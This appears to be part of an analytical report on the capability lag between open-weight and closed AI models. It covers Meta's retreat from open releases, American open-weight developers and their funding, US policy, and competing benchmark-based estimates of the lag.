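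Llama 4's weak results explain why Meta rebuilt its laboratory, but they don't obviously explain why the new laboratory's models were closed, since a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing. Meta may have paused open releases partly for practical reasons. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that Zuckerberg's August essay linked their return to the new laboratory now being up and running.

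A change in Meta's business probably mattered more than any of these. In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that openness cost Meta nothing because it didn't sell access to models. Meta now sells access, and *Muse Wonder* (2026) directs developers to Meta's own service. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, dozens of hosts could be selling the same model within weeks. Meta could still afford this because advertising pays for most of its work, but it would give up income it didn't have in 2024.

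#### What Meta's absence did to the compute ratio

DeepSeek and Moonshot became the leading open-weight developers while Meta released only Llama models of modest quality and then closed models. Their models from May 2025 to January 2026 took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a seventh to a ninth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Anyone who had known only this would have expected a disaster for open-weight models. With closed developers' effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a sevenfold drop in the follower's compute should lengthen the lag by

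ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, or almost 9 months

on top of any effect of the closed developers' own growth. Yet Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 was only about four months in total. DeepSeek and Moonshot had better methods than Meta had used in 2024, including designs that use only a small part of the model for each token. They also had reasoning models to learn from. So one rich company's decision can raise the compute ratio by more than several years of rising costs, but a more efficient developer can take its place.

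### Who pays for American open-weight models

Meta was never the only American company releasing weights, and by the end of 2026 it was no longer the leading one.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Parameters (active) | Weights published | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | December 2026 | Cloud computing and retail |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 975 billion | July 2026 | Investors, a model-training service |
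| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | October 2026 | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | about 500 billion (about 50 billion), as announced | 2026 | Chips |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5 billion) | August 2025 | Subscriptions and access to closed models |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | up to 32 billion | November 2025 | Donations, public money and Nvidia |
| Google | Gemma 4 | up to 31 billion | 2026 | Advertising and cloud computing |

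#### Amazon

Amazon released Ergo, its first large open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, after giving up on a broader programme. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that the company decided to wind down most of its Nova text, image and video models and concentrate its scarce compute on a single frontier model. The team in charge of that work, Frontier Model Research, released Ergo, so Amazon seems to have released the weights of its main project rather than a by-product.

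The benchmark results in the next table come from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are Amazon's internal tests. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | DeepSWE (software) | AI SWE (software) | Ultra Long Horizon | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Amazon Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
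| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 | 35.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 51.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Beam | 42.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Ergo is one point behind Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's longest tasks Claude's score is three and a half times as high. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on both of Amazon's internal tests in the table but loses to it on both public ones. The internal tests, whose data Amazon kept out of training, may be a fairer measure, or Amazon may have built Ergo for the kind of work they contain. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier when it came out.

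Amazon says it is publishing the weights because customers want control over their AI, either by running a model on their own hardware or by adapting it to their own data. Customers also want to spend less. Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies were rethinking their use of the most expensive models, and that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months.

Ergo should also help Amazon sell computing. The company has optimised it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so customers who choose Ergo have a reason to run it in Amazon's data centres. Unlike with GLM-5.3, Amazon owes nobody a share of what it earns from Ergo, and having its own model probably makes it easier to refuse the share that Moonshot wants from Kimi K3.

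#### Start-ups

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company sells a service called Tinker that lets customers train open-weight models for their own purposes. A better free model makes Tinker more useful, and customers who want to keep training a model have more reason to stay than those who only want the cheapest host.

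In October Lambert called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by some margin. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon's tests showed Ergo and Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines, each beating Muse Spark Open on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Inkling 2 Small also beat GLM-5.3 on Amazon's main software test, so a start-up with far less money than Meta can compete with the better Chinese models.

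Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion from Nvidia and other investors in 2025, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week as Muse Spark Open. Beam did worse than Muse Spark Open on most of Amazon's tests. Lambert wrote that without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

Thinking Machines and Reflection want to compete with the best open-weight models. They are limited by how much they can pay because, like Moonshot, they depend on investors. If investors lost patience, both companies could stop releasing their best weights or stop training large models.

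#### Nvidia

Nvidia has more money than almost any other company and a reason to publish models, because others need chips to run them. It also publishes much of its training data and methods, which helps other developers build competing models that need Nvidia's chips too. Yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored under 5 on every test in the table. The model's age or the way Amazon ran it may partly explain these scores, since it did much better on a broad test of office work, scoring 78.7 to Ergo's 86.2.

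Even so, Nvidia doesn't seem to be trying as hard as it could to reach the frontier. The closed developers are among its biggest customers, and an Nvidia model that took their business might push them further towards chips from Google and Amazon. Nvidia benefits from models that are good enough for more companies to adopt AI, but it may gain little from one that beats Claude.

#### Smaller on purpose

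Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models that are far smaller than their closed ones. Google's largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many. Google keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

Such models reach customers that a company's main service can't, including people who want to run AI on a laptop or who aren't allowed to send their data elsewhere. Patience likewise interprets Meta's Muse Glimmer as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. Such models take little revenue from the closed models, which are much better. A company that already has a stronger model can also make them cheaply by distilling it, as Meta did to make Glimmer from Muse Spark.

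European law gives developers another reason to keep their open models small. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption ends at about the level where frontier models begin. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which disqualifies it from the exemption. Llama 3.1 405B was well above that threshold.

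The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is small because it has little money. It releases its data and code as well as its weights, so that researchers can study how its Olmo models were made. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, promised $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million to an Ai2-led project over five years, or about $30 million a year in total. Z.ai, a small developer by American standards, spent about seven times as much on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. Ai2 could not train a model to match Claude on this budget, and it doesn't try to.

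### Washington's support

American officials want domestic open-weight models but have so far encouraged them more than funded them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for leading American open models. A year later, it published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September 2026.

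Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the strongest call for action on 20 November 2026. Their investigators spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese models, focusing mainly on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose these models for being cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as frontier models, and concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

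Their first group of recommendations is to build one. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The two chairs have also urged President Trump to support cheaper American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). But committee chairs can't commit public money on their own. The $75 million from the National Science Foundation remains the clearest example of federal money for an American open-weight developer, and it predates their report by more than a year.

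The chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The same sum would have paid for all of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, but perhaps only ten weeks of it in 2026. A government programme of that size could therefore pay for several good open-weight models some months behind the frontier, but it couldn't keep one level with it for long.

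The chairs' view that America lacked a competitive model became outdated within two weeks. In Amazon's software tests, Ergo completed an average task for $1.41, against $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in about two thirds of the time. Amazon sells Ergo and produced these figures itself, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still scores higher on most of the public benchmarks. But an American company had produced roughly the alternative the chairs wanted, for commercial reasons and before Congress had acted on their recommendations.

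#### Whose models may they copy?

Zuckerberg and the committee chairs disagree about what holds American open models back. Zuckerberg blames restrictions on training data and distillation, which he says apply to American companies but not to their foreign competitors, and he opposes limiting access to foreign models. The chairs blame China for extracting capabilities from American models and want to punish it.

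This matters for the lag because a small American developer that obeys OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can't train a competing model on their outputs. In the earlier example with a compute ratio of ten, giving up a threefold gain from copying would double the lag. If Congress punished only Chinese companies for distillation, American developers might become stronger relative to Chinese ones, but the best open-weight model could still fall further behind the closed ones.

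Meta and Google need this right less than a start-up does, because they can distil their own closed models. Ergo's and Inkling's developers can also learn from Chinese open-weight models, whose licences often allow it. A rule that kept American companies from using those models could therefore slow some of the developers the chairs want to help.

### Money or willingness

The largest American companies can plainly afford to train open models, so the limit is their willingness. If Amazon trained Ergo on between 15.5 and 33 trillion tokens, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did with their models, pretraining would have cost about $9–18 million at DeepSeek-V3's price per operation. Even if other R&D compute made the total ten times higher, it would be below $200 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than a thousand times that on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone.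 The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were several times too low.

Meta had both the money and the willingness when it made Llama 4, but the models disappointed. Its record suggests that a rich company can also fail because it organises its research badly or chooses the wrong design. Such failures would increase the lag for a while, but they aren't particularly connected to rising costs, and they happen to closed developers too, as xAI's Grok 4 showed.

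Rising costs could still widen the gap if they make Meta, Google and Amazon less willing to publish their models. Suppose Amazon earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of cloud revenue. A $200 million model would recover its cost if it brought in $1 billion of extra cloud sales, which seems within reach for a company of Amazon's size. If Amazon instead spent $25 billion, as OpenAI may on R&D compute this year, it would need $125 billion of extra sales to recover the money. No free model is likely to bring in that much, so a company that publishes models to increase cloud sales will probably keep publishing ones good enough to attract customers, but spend much less than a frontier model costs.

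Amazon has another reason not to release an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. It has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing. An open-weight model six months behind Claude gives Amazon's customers a cheap alternative without doing much harm to Anthropic's best products. A model that matched Claude would reduce the value of Amazon's investment and might endanger a customer worth about $10 billion a year.

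## Whether the lag has grown as training costs have risen

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models has not grown steadily since 2023, even though frontier training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year. The lag was longest at the start, when open-weight developers took 16 months to match GPT-4. Most later estimates are between two and ten months, with no steady rise. This suggests that rising costs alone are not enough to push open-weight models further behind.

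The estimates need some care, because two methods can give very different lags for the same model on the same day.

### Epoch AI's three estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, TIME reported. Its example was Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about 16 months after the first version of GPT-4 and matched it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four.

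The drop from twelve months to three is largely the difference between one slow case and an average, so it is not good evidence that the lag collapsed and then began to grow again. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023 and covers most of the period behind the 2024 estimate. Even in the later data, an open model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Open models matched other closed models much faster, and for part of 2024 the gap closed completely.

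The rise from three months to four isn't good evidence of growth either. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes four. Epoch AI had also changed its method. In October it compared when closed and open models reached each score on the ECI. In May, for each day of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better.

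The four-month lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly". It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch AI notes that the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

This also explains why the four-month gap doesn't seem to fit the 8-point score gap that Epoch AI published with it. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, 8 points should take seven months. But the score gap is a simple subtraction, while the method for calculating the time gap resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor. Without that allowance, the two nearly agree. The remaining difference is probably due to the frontier's uneven pace. It moved at about 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026, and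 at that speed 8 points take five months.

### How long each closed leader stayed ahead

Epoch AI's scores, which run to mid-August 2026, also allow a more direct test. The table lists closed models that had the top score when they were released, and the number of months until an open-weight model scored at least as high.

| Closed leader | Released | First open-weight model to match it | Months later |
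|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 6 |

These waits are longer than Epoch AI's averages because each one runs until the open model arrives. The wait fell from 16 months to 4, rose to 9 and has come down a little since. The models from September 2024 to April 2025, taken alone, might have seemed to support the argument, because the wait more than doubled over that period.

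The individual lag figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed o3's score by 0.6 points in December 2025, far less than the margin of error. If it had scored slightly higher, the lag behind o3 would have been under eight months. The last row also slightly understates the lag, because the table omits leading closed models that no open model had matched yet. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, was still ahead of every open-weight model in mid-August.

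#### Llama 3.1 405B: 16 months, 71 days or nothing

Raschka uses another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and works backward from each open-weight model. The lag is the number of days between the release of the model's weights and the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. For Llama 3.1 405B, the lag is 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o.

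Llama's lag can correctly be given as 16 months, measured from GPT-4, which it beat, or 71 days, measured from GPT-4o, which it roughly matched. OpenAI released those two models 14 months apart, but they differ by less than three points on the ECI. When the frontier moves that slowly, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by a year. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis rated Llama equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which makes the lag zero.

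### Does the catch-up time halve in every era?

The strongest evidence against the argument that rising training costs widen the gap comes from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, who found that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has roughly halved in each era. By their count, it fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agentic era. The same trend implies roughly 17 months for the first era, when the model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

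They scaled the scores on four benchmarks typical of each era so that the best result on each was 100, then averaged them. On this scale GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 39.9. The first open model they credit with closing the gap, Llama 3.1 405B, came out a year later and scored 86. On Epoch AI's index, however, Llama 2 70B already scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The margins of error are wide, but if Epoch's index is closer to the truth, the first catch-up took well under a year and the lag did not halve.

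The third era has a similar problem. In Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5, but they start the era with Opus because most experts think its reliability began the agentic era. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, compared with about seven for GPT-4o, the last important model of the first era. By these results, the catch-up time has probably shortened, but it has not halved from each era to the next.

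An open model that matches an era's first model can still trail the current leader. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Public tests and private ones

A benchmark becomes contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. A developer can also build practice tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low partly for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions aren't public.

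Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in the spring of 2026 were 4–6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model passing a given score and an open model passing it, with scores usually set five percentage points apart.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 75% of a public set of software problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

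GLM-5.2 failed 1.3 times as often as GPT-5.5 on the public test and 2.7 times as often on the private one. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, but that can't explain all of the difference. GLM-5.2 may just be bad at translating programs, or the public test may be contaminated, and we can't tell which from one private test.

Private tests can instead make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts set them up badly. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights of Z.ai's model, running it on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test. If that raised its scores, the lag on FrontierMath is overstated.

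Contamination matters to the argument about costs only if it has become worse, because a constant bias would shorten every year's lag on public tests without changing the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the trend was much the same on both kinds of test. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, shows almost the opposite. The lag it measures peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and had shrunk to about 2–3.5 months by June 2026. The peak comes from DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't a reasoning model and came out just after closed developers released their first ones. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, one of the first models to copy those reasoning models. The trend in the lag falls if it is measured from V3 but rises if it is measured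 from R1, so neither is good evidence about the effect of costs.

How long open models took to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, depends just as much on the test. Raschka gives a lag of 130 days for R1, which matches the time between o1-preview's release and R1's. Cloutier and colleagues found a lag of 8.5 months, because by their measure only the updated R1 matched o1-preview. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, no open model had caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which concluded in 2025 that the gap wasn't shrinking.

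### Hacking and long tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models on cyber skills with the same kind of tests since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had earlier measured lags of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

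That is some of the better evidence that the lag has shrunk, because one team did all the testing. But AISI warns against extending the trend. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in AISI's records, and it had not yet seen an open-weight model match them. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6–7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index, so the narrowing may already have stopped.

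Z.ai's own numbers for GLM-5.3 looked far better. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a second benchmark, which requires working attacks. A developer with enough benchmarks to choose from can nearly always find one on which its model leads.

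Other cyber estimates are similar to AISI's. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found open models about 5.7 months behind. The length of tasks the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

Mozilla did a similar calculation with METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It found a lag of about 4.4 months, meaning the closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. More surprisingly, the open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months, while the closed models' doubled only every 5.5 months.

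At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That's hard to believe, since open developers mostly follow closed ones, and Mozilla calls its calculation simplified. Still, the calculation suggests that the lag on long tasks was shrinking during the period it covers. Amazon's results from December 2026 give reason to doubt this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 on Amazon's longest tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.

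### Eight lags for one model

GLM-5.2 is unusually useful for comparing methods of measuring the lag because so many people tested it. Each lag below runs from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched to the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026.

| Source | What it measured | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
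| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Work as an agent | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's scores | ECI | Gemini 3 Pro (slightly higher) | 7 months |

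The developer's own claim gives the shortest lag, as expected. Without it, the estimates still range from 3.4 to 7 months. That spread is as large as most of the disputed changes over time, so comparing years is of little use unless the method stays the same.

The agreement between some of these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the studies share data. Raschka and *How far behind is open-source AI?* both use Artificial Analysis' scores, and Mozilla's estimate of the lag uses METR's data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the general gap has narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, but this finding also comes from external data.

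### What the measured lag leaves out

Raschka mostly measures the lag on the day of release, when an open-weight model is most competitive. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 100 days later. If no other open model passed K3 on this index in between, the lag grew to about 195 days before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The lag would have averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period. For a company that always runs the best open model, this average is a better figure than the release-day lag.

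Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models at release. Ergo doesn't change the overall lag, because K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was already available and better. It matters to customers that can't or won't use a Chinese model, since they are about three months further behind than everyone else.

None of these lags covers models that closed developers haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos around mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a closed developer waited 114 days to release its model and an open developer released its own as soon as training ended, a four-month lag between releases would mean a lag of nearly eight months between the ends of training.

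CAISI's results suggest how much public comparisons missed in mid-2026 by leaving out unreleased models. CAISI tested how well models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview, which wasn't publicly available, scored 57, while the best public model in the test scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Including Mythos Preview widened the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model from 20 points to 36.

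Whether the in-house lead has grown with training costs is unknown. The delay before release was shorter for Mythos than for GPT-4, but two cases are too few to show a trend, and developers say little about what they are holding back.

### The surprise of Kimi K3

When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people took it as proof that the gap was closing. Gordon reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei hadn't expected a Chinese model to come close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as K3 made investors doubt their assumption that American companies could keep their lead by outspending everyone else.

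The surprise shows that some of the people who knew most about frontier training costs had overestimated how much those costs would hold others back. Lambert thought K3 had cut the gap to perhaps 3–5 months, from the 6–9 months people had been debating.

K3 performed about as well as a constant lag of four to six months would have predicted. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how well it did real work. Scientific American noted that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests, but on Epoch AI's index it scored 157.3, slightly below both. That score placed it between closed models from February and March, so it was just under five months behind when its weights came out.

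It did stop what might have become a longer lag. A few weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had been seven months behind on the same scale. By 1 September the score gap had fallen to five points, from an average of eight in January to May. By 4 November, K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which K3 couldn't match, on Raschka's index. That was less than five months after Anthropic released Fable 5 and well before the dates Amodei and Musk had in mind.

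### The lag and the compute ratio

If the argument is right, the lag should rise and fall with the compute ratio. Public compute estimates allow a rough comparison for four closed leaders. Each row pairs a closed leader with the strongest open-weight model that was released within a few months of it and has a compute estimate. The last column repeats the waits from the earlier table.

| Closed leader | Open-weight model | Compute ratio | Months until an open model matched the closed leader |
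|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 2 70B | 26 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7 | 6 |
| o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | about 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3-235B | 14 | 8 |

The lag is longer in the rows where the compute ratio is higher. With only four rows, this could easily be luck, particularly as the estimates for o1 and GPT-5 are speculative. The result also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. xAI's Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B, but GPT-5 was the better model.

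The lag also changed much less than the ratio did. The ratio rose about 20-fold between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At recent growth rates, that alone should have added about 13 months to the lag, but it grew by only two. Meta's large training run had little to do with the first lag, because DeepSeek-V3 was the model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about an eighth of Claude's estimated compute. Better methods and copying evidently made up for most of the difference.

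There are no good estimates of closed developers' training compute for 2026. If their largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-5, they reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July, 14 to 30 times the estimate for Kimi K3. So the ratio may be about the same as in 2025, or it may have doubled.

The lag's history counts against the simple argument that higher costs alone widen the gap, because costs rose the whole time while the lag fell sharply, then rose and fell again. But it hardly tests the version of the argument that depends on the compute ratio. If the ratio has been roughly constant since early 2025, the lag should be roughly constant too under that version. The ratio may instead have risen while copying improved enough to hide the effect. The measurements are consistent with both cases.

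The available estimates also could not detect slow growth in the lag. In the earlier example of a rising compute ratio, the lag grows by only 2.3 months a year, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for October 2025 was more than four months wide. At that rate, it would probably take at least two years to be sure that the lag was growing.

The lag has grown slowly, if at all. Between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best open-weight score on Epoch AI's index rose by 17.6 points, or about 12 a year, while the frontier gained about 14 a year. At those rates the lag grows by about 1.8 months a year. Fast growth would have been obvious, because if open-weight models had improved at only half the frontier's pace, the lag would have grown by six months every year and would now be close to a year and a half. The 1.8-month estimate depends on where the count starts. Counting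 from DeepSeek-V3, released less than four weeks before R1, open-weight models gained about 15 points a year, which would mean a shrinking lag.
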